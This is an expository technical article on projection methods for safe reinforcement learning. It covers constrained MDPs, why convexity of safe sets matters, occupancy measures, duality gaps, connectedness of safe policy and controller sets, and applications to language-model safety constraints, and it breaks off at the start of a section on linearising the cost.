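# Projection methods for safe policies and the shape of safety constraint sets

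## Safe sets, projection and why convexity matters

A projection method makes a learned decision rule safe by moving the rule, or its output, to the nearest point in a set that counts as safe. Researchers have applied such methods to simulated robots, traffic control and, more recently, language models. Projection is an old optimisation tool with strong guarantees, but most of them hold only for convex sets.

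### Policies, costs and safe sets

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its decision rule, called a *policy*, gives the probability of each action in each situation. Today the policy is usually a neural network.

The standard model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, build it from a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s'|s,a)$ that gives the chance of each next state, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, usually below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ then has a return, the average discounted total of its rewards:

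$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest return. If the reward is for arriving early, the highest-return driving policy may well tailgate.

A *constrained* MDP adds one or more cost functions $c_i(s,a)$, for instance 1 whenever the car enters a dangerous state and 0 otherwise, and a limit $d_i$ for each. The expected cost $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ has the same form as the return, with the cost in place of the reward. The task is now to maximise $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i$ for every $i$, and the limits carve out a set of acceptable policies:

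$$\Pi_{\text{safe}} = \{\pi : J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i \text{ for all } i\}.$$

This is the safe set. Kushwaha and colleagues use the name "feasible policy set", and they assume that it contains at least one policy.

Expected cost is an average, so a limit on it can permit rare but severe harm. A limit of 1, for example, allows a policy that has a cost of 0 in 99 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, add that expected cost does not directly show whether the current state is drifting towards a violation, and that the learning signal becomes sparser as violations become rarer. Some requirements therefore apply at every step. A robot arm that exceeds its torque limit even once may break its motor.

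Hao and colleagues also use "safe set" for the set of *states* that currently meet all constraints. They distinguish it from the set of states from which the policy will never cause a violation. A car travelling at 100 km/h two metres behind a stopped lorry is in the first set but not the second. The term is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether the set contains policies, states, actions or weights.

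### The nearest safe point

The projection of a point $y$ onto a set $S$ is the point of $S$ closest to $y$:

$$P_S(y) = \arg\min_{x\in S}\|x-y\|.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is Euclidean distance; the nearest point can be different under other measures, such as Bregman divergences. For example, the point $(3,4)$ lies at distance 5 from the origin, and its projection onto the disc of radius 1 around the origin is $(0.6, 0.8)$, on the rim. A point already inside the disc stays where it is. Much of the appeal for safety work is that a policy that meets the limits keeps its behaviour, and one that breaks them changes as little as possible, as measured by the chosen distance.

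A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Kuznetsov (2024), in *On analytic characterization of convex sets in $\mathbb{R}^m$ (a survey)*, credits the notion to Hermann Minkowski at the end of the 19th century. Discs, boxes and half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary) are convex, while rings, crescents and pairs of separate discs are not. If the points are policies, convexity means that every blend on the segment between two safe policies is also safe, which is a strong requirement when the policies are represented by network weights.

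A set does not need to be convex to have a nearest point. Any nonempty closed set in $\mathbb{R}^n$, meaning one that includes its boundary, has one, as Gutev (2026) points out in *Kirszbraun's Intersection Property and Nonexpansive Extensions*. A limit written with $\le$ produces a closed set as long as the cost varies continuously with the policy. With a strict $<$, there may be no nearest point, because for every point in the set there may be another that is closer.

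Convexity also makes the nearest point to $y$ unique. Suppose two points of the set are each at distance 5 from $y$ and 6 apart from each other. Their midpoint is at distance $\sqrt{5^2-3^2}=4$ from $y$. A convex set contains that midpoint, so neither of the two points is the nearest.

Convexity also supplies a test for the answer. Gutev proves that a point $a$ of a convex set $A$ is the closest one to $y$ exactly when

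$$\langle y-a,\; x-a\rangle \le 0 \quad\text{for every } x\in A,$$

that is, when the directions from $a$ to $y$ and from $a$ to any other point of the set never form an acute angle. To see why, walk from $a$ a small fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards $x$. The squared distance to $y$ changes by $-2\lambda\langle y-a,x-a\rangle+\lambda^2\|x-a\|^2$. With a positive inner product, a short enough walk brings the walker nearer to $y$, and convexity keeps the walker inside the set, so $a$ cannot have been the closest point. Conversely, if no inner product is positive, no point of the set can beat $a$.

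Geometrically, the test checks that the flat surface (hyperplane) through $a$ perpendicular to the line from $a$ to $y$ has the whole set on one side and $y$ on the other. For the disc, this surface is the line $0.6x_1+0.8x_2=1$. The left-hand side is at most 1 at every point of the disc and 5 at $(3,4)$. The test can therefore verify a projection without repeating the search for it. A solver can also stop when it finds no improving direction at its current point, because in a convex set, moving toward any closer point would be an improving direction.

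The last property concerns pairs of points. Let $y$ and $z$ have projections $a$ and $b$. Applying the test once at $a$ and once at $b$, and adding the two inequalities, gives

$$\|a-b\|^2 \le \langle y-z,\,a-b\rangle \le \|y-z\|\,\|a-b\|,$$

so $\|a-b\|\le\|y-z\|$. Projection onto a closed convex set never moves two points further apart; it is *non-expansive*. *Asymptotics of constrained $M$-estimation under convexity* (2025) relies on this property to show that projecting an average of noisy data gives an answer that settles down as the data grow. *Nonconvex notions of regularity and convergence of fundamental algorithms for feasibility problems* (2012) records a stronger version, firm non-expansiveness: the squared distance between the projections, plus the squared difference between the two displacements, is at most the original squared distance. Two points keep their full separation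 only if the projection shifts both by exactly the same amount.

This matters because training algorithms work from estimates. If the input to the projection is off by 0.1, the output is off by at most 0.1, however many times the algorithm repeats the step. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) use this fact to derive worst-case bounds on reward and cost in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*.

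### What a nonconvex set loses

Motzkin's theorem states that a closed set in $\mathbb{R}^m$ is convex if and only if every point of the space has a unique nearest point in the set. For any nonconvex closed set, then, at least one starting point has no unique projection. By Gutev's account, Motzkin's 1935 proof covered the plane, while Bunt in 1934 and Kritikos in 1938 independently proved the result for $m$ dimensions.

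The "only if" direction of the theorem is the one that matters for safety work. If a closed safe set is not convex, at least one unsafe point has two or more equally near safe points, whatever algorithm is used. An implementation can break the tie by a fixed rule, but the projection then jumps at that point. A slight shift towards any one of the tied safe points makes it the unique nearest point, so almost identical inputs end up far apart.

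When a robot is driving straight at a round post of radius 1 centred at the origin, the safe positions are those on or outside the post's edge, and this set is not convex. The centre of the post is equally far from every point of the edge, so it has no unique projection. Two planned positions at $(0.01,0)$ and $(-0.01,0)$ are 0.02 apart, but their projections, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, are 2 apart, so projection magnifies an error a hundredfold. Either projection is safe, but their average is the centre of the post.

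The angle test also fails here. The nearest safe position to $(0.5,0)$ is $(1,0)$, but the safe position $(-1,0)$ gives an inner product of $+1$, so the test rejects a correct answer. Local search can instead accept a wrong answer on sets such as two separate discs. A solver that starts in the farther disc may stay there and report the nearest point in that disc as the projection.

A randomly chosen point is almost surely not ambiguous. *On an old theorem of Erdös about ambiguous locus* (2020) recounts Erdős's 1946 proof that countably many surfaces, each of finite area, cover all the ambiguous points, which therefore fill no volume. But near those surfaces, a small estimation error can switch the answer to a distant one. The same paper cites Zamfirescu's finding that for most compact (closed and bounded) sets, in a technical sense of "most", the ambiguous points are dense, meaning that one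 lies arbitrarily close to any point. A safe set that comes from a smooth cost function will usually look nothing like these typical compact sets, which are a dust of scattered points.

The *reach* of a set, which Herbert Federer introduced in 1959, is a more useful quantity. *Submanifolds of class $C^{1,\alpha}$ and sets with positive $\mu$-reach* (2026) defines it as the largest distance from the set within which the projection stays unique. Convex sets have infinite reach. The region around the post has reach 1, and two safe regions with a gap of 0.1 between them have a reach of at most 0.05. If a method's steps always stay closer to the safe set than its reach, there is always a single nearest point to return to, but using this fact requires some knowledge of the set's shape.

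### What current methods project

The point that moves can be an action, a whole policy, a change to a network's weights, or an activation, which is one of the internal vectors a network computes on the way to its output. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one while the system runs. The training method of Yang and colleagues follows each reward-improving update with a move to the closest policy in the constraint set. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) projects fine-tuning weight updates into a subspace that leaves a language model's outputs on a collection of harmful prompts unchanged. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) shifts a language model's hidden state to a nearby one whose features fall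 inside a learned polytope, a region with flat faces.

The language-model cases fit the same framework closely. Chen and colleagues treat the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, the model as the policy, and harms as costs that must stay within a limit.

Subspaces and polytopes are convex, so in several of these methods the designer has imposed convexity by choosing the form of the set. Markgraf and colleagues assume a convex set of safe actions and call this assumption mild because engineers commonly build such sets as convex inner approximations. That is fair for a filter whose designer chooses the set, but less obviously so when the cost function and the network together determine it.

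### Oscillation, infeasibility and silent violation

**Oscillation** means that successive iterates keep moving between points, or back and forth across the safety limit, without settling. *CSPO* (2026) describes how updates in Lagrangian methods may overshoot the limit and then swing around it. These methods penalize cost and adjust the weight of the penalty during training. Yang and colleagues saw the cost of one such method fluctuate in a task where a simulated agent earns reward for moving in a wide circle but must stay within a smaller safe region.

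**Infeasibility** means that no point satisfies all of a problem's requirements. An update step can be infeasible even when safe policies exist. Constrained policy optimization, an earlier method by Achiam and colleagues, searches for an update that stays close to the current policy and meets the cost limit. If the current policy exceeds the limit by too much, no nearby policy meets it, so the step has no solution.

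A **silent violation** occurs when a policy breaks the true requirement but passes the algorithm's own check. For example, a driver who holds the speedometer at 50 on oversized tyres is doing 55. In projection methods, this usually happens because the check uses a simplified version of the requirement. Yang and colleagues check a linear approximation of the expected cost, and their bound allows the true cost to exceed the limit by an amount that grows with the step size.

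The convergence analysis of Yang and colleagues assumes a closed and convex constraint set. They acknowledge that the real set "is maybe non-convex", but argue that the linear approximation is accurate enough locally when the steps are small. In their experiments, two traffic-control tasks showed slightly more violation than the easier tasks, which they attribute partly to the nonconvexity of the constraint set. This leaves open how much of a guarantee proved for a convex set still holds when the safe set of the actual policy is not convex.

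## Working out the shape of a policy's safe set

The shape of a safe set depends on the coordinates used to describe the policy. The same set of policies, defined by a single cost limit, can be convex in visit frequencies, nonconvex in action probabilities and split into two separate pieces in network weights.

### A policy with two choices

A robot outside a room enters with probability $p$ and, once inside, takes a risk with probability $q$, such as a shortcut past a shelf of glass. A run has cost 1 if the robot takes the risk and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is $pq$, which must not exceed 0.16. Each policy is a point $(p,q)$ in the unit square, and the safe set is the part where $pq\le 0.16$.

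The policy $(1,0.1)$ always enters but seldom takes the risk, while $(0.1,1)$ seldom enters but then always takes it. Each costs 0.1. Their midpoint, $(0.55,0.55)$, costs 0.3025, almost twice the limit, so the safe set is not convex. (The unsafe region is the convex one here, as it was for the round post.)

The policy $(1,1)$ takes the risk on every run. For a point on the curve $pq=0.16$, the squared distance to $(1,1)$ is $(p+q-1)^2+0.68$, which is smallest when $p+q=1$. Two safe policies satisfy this, $(0.8,0.2)$ and $(0.2,0.8)$, both at distance 0.82. Under the first, the robot usually goes in and is usually careful, while under the second it usually stays out but is usually reckless when it goes in.

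So the projection jumps, sending $(1,0.99)$ to about $(0.80,0.20)$ and $(0.99,1)$ to about $(0.20,0.80)$. The average of the two results is $(0.5,0.5)$, which has a cost of 0.25 and is unsafe. Ties for the nearest safe point occur only on the diagonal beyond $(0.8,0.8)$, so the safe set has a reach of about 0.57.

### The same limit in visit frequencies

We can also describe each policy by how often a run ends in each of three ways: the robot stays out, visits carefully, or visits and takes the risk. These frequencies are $1-p$, $p(1-q)$ and $pq$. The policy $(1,0.1)$ becomes $(0,\,0.9,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,1)$ becomes $(0.9,\,0,\,0.1)$. Their midpoint is $(0.45,\,0.45,\,0.1)$. A robot with these frequencies enters in $p=0.55$ of its runs and takes the risk in $q=0.1/0.55\approx 0.18$ of its visits, so the cost is still 0.1.

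This midpoint is equivalent to tossing a coin before each run and following one of the two policies to the end. The midpoint in $(p,q)$ mixes the policies separately at each choice, so a run can follow one policy when choosing whether to enter and the other when choosing whether to take the risk.

In the new coordinates the policies fill a triangle whose corners are "stay out", "enter carefully" and "enter and take the risk". The cost limit cuts off the risky corner along a straight line and leaves a convex, four-sided region. The policy $(1,1)$ is the risky corner, and it now has one nearest safe point, $(0.42,\,0.42,\,0.16)$, which corresponds to $p=0.58$ and $q\approx0.28$.

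The general form of these frequencies is the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted:

$$\eta_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1. Since each cost $c(s,a)$ belongs to one state and one action, the expected cost is a weighted sum of the entries:

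$$J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,\eta_\pi(s,a).$$

A limit on this sum is a half-space. Not every list of frequencies is achievable, because a policy can only spend time in states it reaches. The achievable ones are the non-negative solutions of a balance equation for each state $s'$,

$$\sum_a\eta(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,\eta(s,a),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states. Time spent in $s'$ comes from starting there or from arriving there. With finitely many states and actions these linear conditions define a polytope, as Müller and Montúfar (2021) recall in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, and its corners belong to deterministic policies. Adding expected-cost limits slices the polytope with more flat cuts. However many limits there are, the safe set stays a polytope.

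We recover the policy by division, $\pi(a|s)=\eta(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\eta(s,a')$, which does not preserve convexity. The quotient is also undefined for a state the policy never visits, which is why all the policies $(0,q)$ map to the single corner "stay out".

Müller and Montúfar show that expected totals are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities. Along the straight line between two policies, the degree of these polynomials is at most the number of states in which the policies differ. If they differ in only one state, the occupancy measure also moves along a straight line, so every blend of two safe policies is safe. In the example, $pq$ is linear in $q$ once $p$ is fixed. Almost any two trained networks will differ in at least two states, so a blend of them may be unsafe even if both are safe.

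### What network weights add

Suppose the network has one weight for each choice, with $p=\sigma(\theta_1)$ and $q=\sigma(\theta_2)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number into the range 0 to 1. The policies $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.1,0.9)$ each have a cost of 0.09. Their weights are about $(2.2,-2.2)$ and $(-2.2,2.2)$. The midpoint of these weights is $(0,0)$, which gives $p=q=0.5$ and a cost of 0.25.

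A hidden layer can split the set of safe weights in two, which is worse than bending it. Suppose the robot always enters, so that the cost is $q$, and let $q=\sigma(-w_1w_2)$, where $w_1$ leads into a single hidden unit and $w_2$ leads out of it. The safe policies form a single interval, $0\le q\le0.16$, so the weights must satisfy $w_1w_2\ge1.66$. This means both weights are positive or both are negative, and no safe path connects the two regions. For example, $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$ encode the same policy, with a cost of 0.018, but the cost halfway between them, at $(0,0)$, is 0.5.

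Adding a spare second hidden unit connects the two pieces, though the set is still not convex. With $q=\sigma(-w_1w_2-w_3w_4)$, we can start at $(2,2,0,0)$ and raise $w_3$ and $w_4$ together to 2. The second unit then keeps the policy safe by itself, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ can move together through zero to $-2$. Finally, $w_3$ and $w_4$ can return to 0, which completes the path to $(-2,-2,0,0)$.

### Requirements other than expected cost

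**A forbidden action** is the easiest case. The condition $\pi(a|s)=0$, or a cap $\pi(a|s)\le\varepsilon$, is linear in both the action probabilities and the occupancy measure, where the cap becomes $\eta(s,a)\le\varepsilon\sum_{a'}\eta(s,a')$. But the usual softmax output layer gives every action a positive probability, so no finite weights satisfy an outright ban, and the designer has to remove the action from the output.

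**The probability of ever failing** equals the expected cost if a run ends at its first failure and that failure costs 1. For runs of bounded length, with the step number included in the state, a limit on this probability is then linear in the undiscounted visit frequencies. If runs continue after a failure, the state must also record whether one has already occurred. With discounting, the expected cost no longer equals the probability of failing. For example, with $\gamma=0.99$, a policy certain to fail at step 200 has a discounted cost of $0.99^{200}\approx0.13$, which is within a limit of 0.16.

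A **tail risk** constraint limits the average cost of the worst runs, say the worst tenth. The set of policies that meet it is not convex, even under coin-toss mixing. Suppose one policy costs 1 on every run, and another costs 10 on one run in a hundred and 0 otherwise. The worst tenth of runs averages 1 under each, so both meet a limit of 1. A coin toss between them gives a cost of 10 on 0.5% of runs and a cost of 1 on about half, so the worst tenth averages 1.45 and the mixture exceeds the limit.

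For a total cost $Z$, the average over the worst tenth is the minimum over thresholds $t$ of $t+\mathbb{E}[\max(Z-t,0)]/0.1$. If the state also records the cost so far, each fixed $t$ gives a linear condition on the occupancy measure, and a policy is safe if it meets the condition for at least one $t$. The safe set is therefore a union of convex pieces, which is usually not convex. If the state doesn't record the cost so far, occupancy measures cannot express the limit at all, because two policies can have the same visit frequencies but very different costs in their worst runs.

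### What zero duality gap does and does not give

For expected costs, the hidden convexity has a well-known consequence for Lagrangian methods, also called multiplier methods. With a penalty weight $\lambda\ge0$, the multiplier, they maximise

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d).$$

For any penalty weight $\lambda$, the best penalised score is at least as high as the best return of a safe policy, because a safe policy incurs no net penalty. The *duality gap* is the smallest difference between the two over all $\lambda$. It is often positive in nonconvex problems, and then no $\lambda$ reproduces the constrained optimum.

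Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). Their proof averages the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different sets of limits. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so some policy has this average as its occupancy measure. Return and costs are linear in the occupancy measure, so this policy meets the averaged limits and achieves the averaged return. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the limits, which implies a zero gap by a standard theorem.

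The two-choice example shows this in numbers. If a careful visit earns 1 and a risky one earns 2, the return is $p+pq$. The best safe policy is $(1,0.16)$, with a return of 1.16. The best penalised score is $2-0.84\lambda$ for $\lambda\le1$ and $1+0.16\lambda$ for $\lambda\ge1$. Its lowest value, at $\lambda=1$, is also 1.16.

At $\lambda=1$, however, every policy that always enters has the same score, whatever its $q$. Slightly below 1, the best response is $(1,1)$, with a cost of 1; slightly above, it is $(1,0)$, with a cost of 0. An algorithm that keeps finding the best policy for the current multiplier and then adjusts the multiplier will swing between these two policies. The costs may average 0.16 over many iterations without any single policy coming near it. The zero gap guarantees the right value but doesn't prevent this oscillation. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*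 (2021) uses this theorem to rule out nonconvexity as a possible cause of trouble with weighted rewards. That fits the example, since the oscillation would occur in the convex triangle too.

The result also holds approximately for neural network policies. Paternain and colleagues assume a network family that can match any policy to within a total difference of $\varepsilon$ in action probabilities at every state. The occupancy measures then differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total, so the approximation is close if the family is rich enough. The bound is loose for long horizons. For example, with $\gamma=0.99$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 allows a difference of 0.1. Paternain and colleagues also point out that the theorem does not supply a procedure, since finding the best penalised policy is intractable in general.

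The gap can reappear when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy must meet its limits in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the gap is positive when one transition probability can lie anywhere in a range, but vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value. This is probably because the policy with the averaged occupancy measure depends on the transition probabilities, so a single policy may not achieve the average under every model in the range.

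The theorem is much less useful for projection methods. It shows that two optimal returns are equal, but a projection has to find the *nearest point*, which depends on the distance and coordinates used. In the two-choice example, the duality gap is zero, yet $(1,1)$ has two nearest safe policies. With the single hidden unit, the theorem still holds even though the safe weights form two separate pieces. Zero duality gap is therefore a reason to use multipliers, but any projection in weight space needs a separate argument.

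### When the safe set is in one piece

A nonconvex set can still be connected, meaning that a continuous path inside the set joins any two of its points. Connectedness is weaker than convexity, but it matters in training. If the safe set is in several separate pieces, a method that takes small steps and never leaves the set cannot reach a better policy in another piece. A projection may also land in a piece that contains only poor policies.

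Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in ordinary MDPs with finitely many states and actions, the set of policies whose average reward is at least a given level is connected. If the reward is the negative of the cost, this is the set of policies whose average cost is at most a given limit. They also extended the result to discounted totals.

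The proof builds the path explicitly. Let $\mu_1(s)$ and $\mu_2(s)$ be the long-run fractions of time that policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ spend in state $s$. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, define

$$\pi_\alpha(a|s)=\frac{\alpha\,\mu_1(s)\,\pi_1(a|s)+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_2(s)\,\pi_2(a|s)}{\alpha\,\mu_1(s)+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_2(s)}.$$

In each state, this averages the two policies with more weight on the one that visits the state more often. Zeng and colleagues check that $\pi_\alpha$ spends a fraction $\alpha\mu_1(s)+(1-\alpha)\mu_2(s)$ of its time in state $s$. Its state-action frequencies are therefore the average of the original policies' frequencies, with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, and its cost cannot exceed the higher of the two policies' costs. In the two-choice example, the path from $(1,0.1)$ to $(0.1,1)$ is the curve $pq=0.1$. Halfway along it, $q=(0.5\cdot1\cdot0.1+0.5\cdot0.1\cdot1)/0.55\approx0.18$,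 as before.

The theorem assumes that every policy eventually visits every state and does not get locked into a fixed cycle. Without this assumption, the formula may divide by zero or jump. On the path from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0.1)$, for instance, $q$ drops from 1 to 0.1 the moment $p$ becomes positive. The example's safe set is still connected, because $q$ can change freely while $p=0$, but proving this takes a separate argument.

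For neural networks, Zeng and colleagues prove the same property in weight space under further conditions:

- Each state has its own distinct feature vector as the network's input.
- The activation function is strictly increasing or decreasing and takes every real value. Leaky ReLU qualifies; ordinary ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs, does not.
- The first layer has at least $2|\mathcal S|$ units, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, and the layers narrow from there to the output.

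The width serves the same purpose as the second hidden unit above. The proof first changes the weights of each network without changing its policy, until the later layers of the two networks agree. It then adjusts the first layer so that the policy follows $\pi_\alpha$, which is possible because a layer that wide can produce any table of action probabilities. The authors concede that the condition is impractical when there are many states. A problem with 10,000 states would need 20,000 units in the first layer, and for continuous states no finite width is enough.

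Under the same assumptions, the safe set should also be connected for any number of expected-cost limits, though this is an inference from the proof. The formula for the path contains no reward or cost, and every expected cost changes linearly along the path between its endpoint values. If both endpoints meet all the limits, so does every policy between them. The shared path matters because the intersection of connected sets need not be connected. For example, a bar laid across a ring meets it in two separate places. The network version also follows a path that does not depend on the reward. Zeng and colleagues use the shared path for a different purpose, to prove a theorem on defence against tampered rewards. The path also preserves caps on action probabilities, since $\pi_\alpha$ is a weighted average in each state, but the argument does not extend to tail-risk limits.

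A projection onto a connected set may not be unique, as the two-choice example showed, and a local search may still fail. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a volcano-shaped function. Its high regions are always a disc or a ring, so they are connected, but a gradient method can get stuck at the flat point in the middle of the crater. They also construct a function with two separate peaks and no other flat points, where gradient methods do well even though the high regions are disconnected.

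### Controllers with restricted information

Control theory has studied policies that cannot choose freely in every state. In this work, the systems are linear and "safe" means *stable*, meaning that the system returns to rest after a disturbance instead of drifting away. The entries of the controller's matrices correspond to network weights.

If a controller can use any linear combination of the full state, the set of stabilising controllers is connected but generally not convex, as Feng and Lavaei (2020) show in *Connectivity Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Static Decentralized Controllers*. A change of variables maps this set onto a convex one.

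Partial measurements can split the set. *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (2021) works through the smallest case, a single quantity $x$ that grows on its own, with $\dot x=x+u$. The controller keeps an internal variable $\xi$ and follows

$$\dot\xi=a\,\xi+b\,x,\qquad u=c\,\xi.$$

The combined system is stable exactly when $a<-1$ and $bc<a$. The settings $(a,b,c)=(-2,2,-2)$ and $(-2,-2,2)$ both satisfy this, since $bc=-4$. At their midpoint, $(-2,0,0)$, the policy does not respond to $x$, so $x$ grows without bound. Since $bc<a<-1$, neither $b$ nor $c$ can be zero, so the stabilising set has two separate pieces, one with $b>0$ and $c<0$ and the other with $b<0$ and $c>0$.

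This split does little harm to a search, because the two controllers are the same except that the sign of $\xi$ is reversed, as with the weights $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$ earlier. The paper proves that the set of such controllers, with as many internal variables as the system has states, never has more than two pieces. When there are two, each mirrors the other, so a search confined to one piece misses no behaviour. *Connectivity of the Feasible and Sublevel Sets of Dynamic Output Feedback Control* (2022) finds the same bound of two after adding a limit on how strongly disturbances may be amplified. In its numerical example, the two pieces merge when $x$ decays on its own instead of growing. For plain stability, they merge because doing nothing is then safe, so $b$ and $c$ can pass through zero.

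The safe set can split into many more pieces under decentralised control, where each local controller uses only some of the measurements. This restriction forces many entries of the matrix to be zero or ties them together. Feng and Lavaei construct systems of $n$ variables in which each of $n-1$ free numbers $k_i$ must lie either below a gap or above it. In one instance with $n=3$, each number must be below $-2$ or above 1, which gives four pieces. In general there are at least $2^{n-1}$ pieces, or more than a million for $n=21$. For a second family, they draw the system's parameters at random, and the expected number of pieces is still at least $(3/2)^{n-2}$.

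A smooth change of variables cannot make these problems convex, because it preserves the number of pieces and a convex set has only one. Feng and Lavaei prove that even with a large enough penalty on instability, some instances have exponentially many local minima, at least one for each piece. A local method may then need exponentially many starting points unless we know something about where the good solution lies.

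Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi (2019), in *On Topological and Metrical Properties of Stabilizing Feedback Gains*, get exponential growth in the number of pieces from a simpler construction. A two-variable system has one free number $t$ and is stable for every value except $t=1$, so placing $k$ copies side by side gives $2^k$ pieces. The boundaries between these pieces have no thickness, so an algorithm that takes finite steps could cross one without detecting it. At $t=1$ there is no nearest stable setting, because stability is defined by a strict inequality. The gap from $-2$ to 1 in Feng and Lavaei's example is a more serious obstacle.

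These constructions use special structures to show what can happen. Feng and Lavaei also prove that for highly damped systems, which settle quickly on their own, the set is connected under any pattern of restrictions. In their three-variable example, a small increase in damping merges the four pieces.

### Partial observation in reinforcement learning

The corresponding model in reinforcement learning is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the policy receives an observation that may not identify the state. A *memoryless* policy chooses its action from the current observation alone.

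If two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ always produce the same observation, a memoryless policy must act identically in both. In occupancy measures this means

$$\eta(s_1,a)\sum_{a'}\eta(s_2,a')=\eta(s_2,a)\sum_{a'}\eta(s_1,a'),$$

an equation between products, which describes a curved surface. Müller and Montúfar derive such conditions in general and show that the achievable occupancy measures form a *semi-algebraic* set, one that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe. The cost limits are still flat cuts, but the body they cut is no longer a polytope.

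In the two-choice example, suppose the doorway and the room look the same to the robot, so that a single probability $p$ determines its choice between "go on" and "hold back" in both places. The available policies then form a single curve in the triangle, and the coin-toss mixture of two of them is usually not available.

With the original cost, the safe policies have $p^2\le0.16$, or $p\le0.4$, so the safe set is still one piece. If the harm instead comes from entering and then holding back, as when a robot stops in the middle of a busy room, the expected cost is $p(1-p)$, and the limit of 0.16 allows $p\le0.2$ or $p\ge0.8$ but nothing in between. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether partial observation can disconnect the safe set, and this example shows that it can for memoryless policies. A robot that remembers whether it has already entered can choose its two probabilities separately,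 and its safe set is again one piece.

The same seems to happen in larger problems. In *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs*, Anderson and Montúfar (2026) study the set of achievable value functions, which list a policy's expected discounted reward from each starting state. This set has flat sides under full observation. Under partial observation, parts of its boundary are curved, and in a worked two-state case these parts are arcs of hyperbolas. Rewards can then have isolated local optima.

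To see how often this happens, they generated random POMDPs with 4 to 12 states and ran gradient ascent 50 times on each from random starting points. Depending on the size of the problem, an average of 10% to 37% of runs ended more than 0.01 below the best run, compared with 0% to 5% on the same problems with full observation. In a further experiment, 64% of cases with 8 states and 86% of cases with 24 states had more than one optimum.

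These results are about reward, and the value-function set is not the safe set. But if we take negative cost as the reward, every strict local optimum that isn't the best overall implies a cost limit at which the safe set is disconnected. This is because the policies that reach a level just below that optimum's score include an isolated patch around it. Anderson and Montúfar call their count of optima a lower bound, since 50 starts may miss some. But the count could also be too high, because they treat final scores more than 0.1 apart as different optima, and even under full observation the scores from different starts sometimes spread by 0.2 or 0.3. Some of the extra optima may therefore be unfinished runs. The typical spread under partial observation, between 5 and 27, is far too large for unfinished runs to explain.

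The effect persisted when policies could also use the previous one or two observations. The share of suboptimal runs fell from 32% to 13% in one of four problem sizes and rose in the other three.

### Which case a trained network resembles

A robot policy that turns camera images into motor commands meets almost none of the conditions of the connectedness theorem. Its states are continuous, its observations are partial, and it has far too few units to set its behaviour separately in each state. In these respects it resembles the restricted controllers and the memoryless POMDP policies.

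A language model is a less clear case. Its policy depends on the whole text so far, so lack of memory is a minor restriction. Müller and Montúfar note that a POMDP with unlimited memory is equivalent to a fully observed problem whose states are beliefs. The width condition is hopeless, though. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens, and the theorem would require twice as many units. The same weights must serve all these texts, which ties the model's behaviour in one situation to its behaviour in others. (A method that projects activations onto a polytope has a convex target, but that says nothing about the shape of the safe weights.)

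These results don't prove that the safe weights of a large network form many disconnected pieces. The exponential counts come from linear controllers with few free parameters, while large networks have spare capacity. Spare capacity can join pieces that are duplicate encodings of one policy, as the second hidden unit did, but not pieces that are separate as policies, such as $p\le0.2$ and $p\ge0.8$, because a continuous path through the weights produces a continuous path through the policies.

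It is prudent to assume that a neural policy's safe set is not convex and may not be connected. One way to test convexity is to take two sets of trained weights that both meet the limit and measure the expected cost at several points on the segment between them. If any point clearly violates the limit, the set is not convex, but finding no violation is little evidence about the rest of the set. A useful second check is to run the projection from slightly different starting weights. If the results are far apart, either two distant points in the safe set are almost equally close to the starting weights, or the solver is stuck at a local solution.

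## Replacing the safe set with one that can be projected onto

Nobody can write down the exact boundary of a neural policy's safe set, so projection methods project onto a simpler, usually convex *surrogate set* instead. A surrogate that lies entirely inside the true set is an *inner approximation*, and all its points are safe. If any part of the surrogate extends outside the true set, the projection may return an unsafe point without detecting the violation.

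### Linearising the cost

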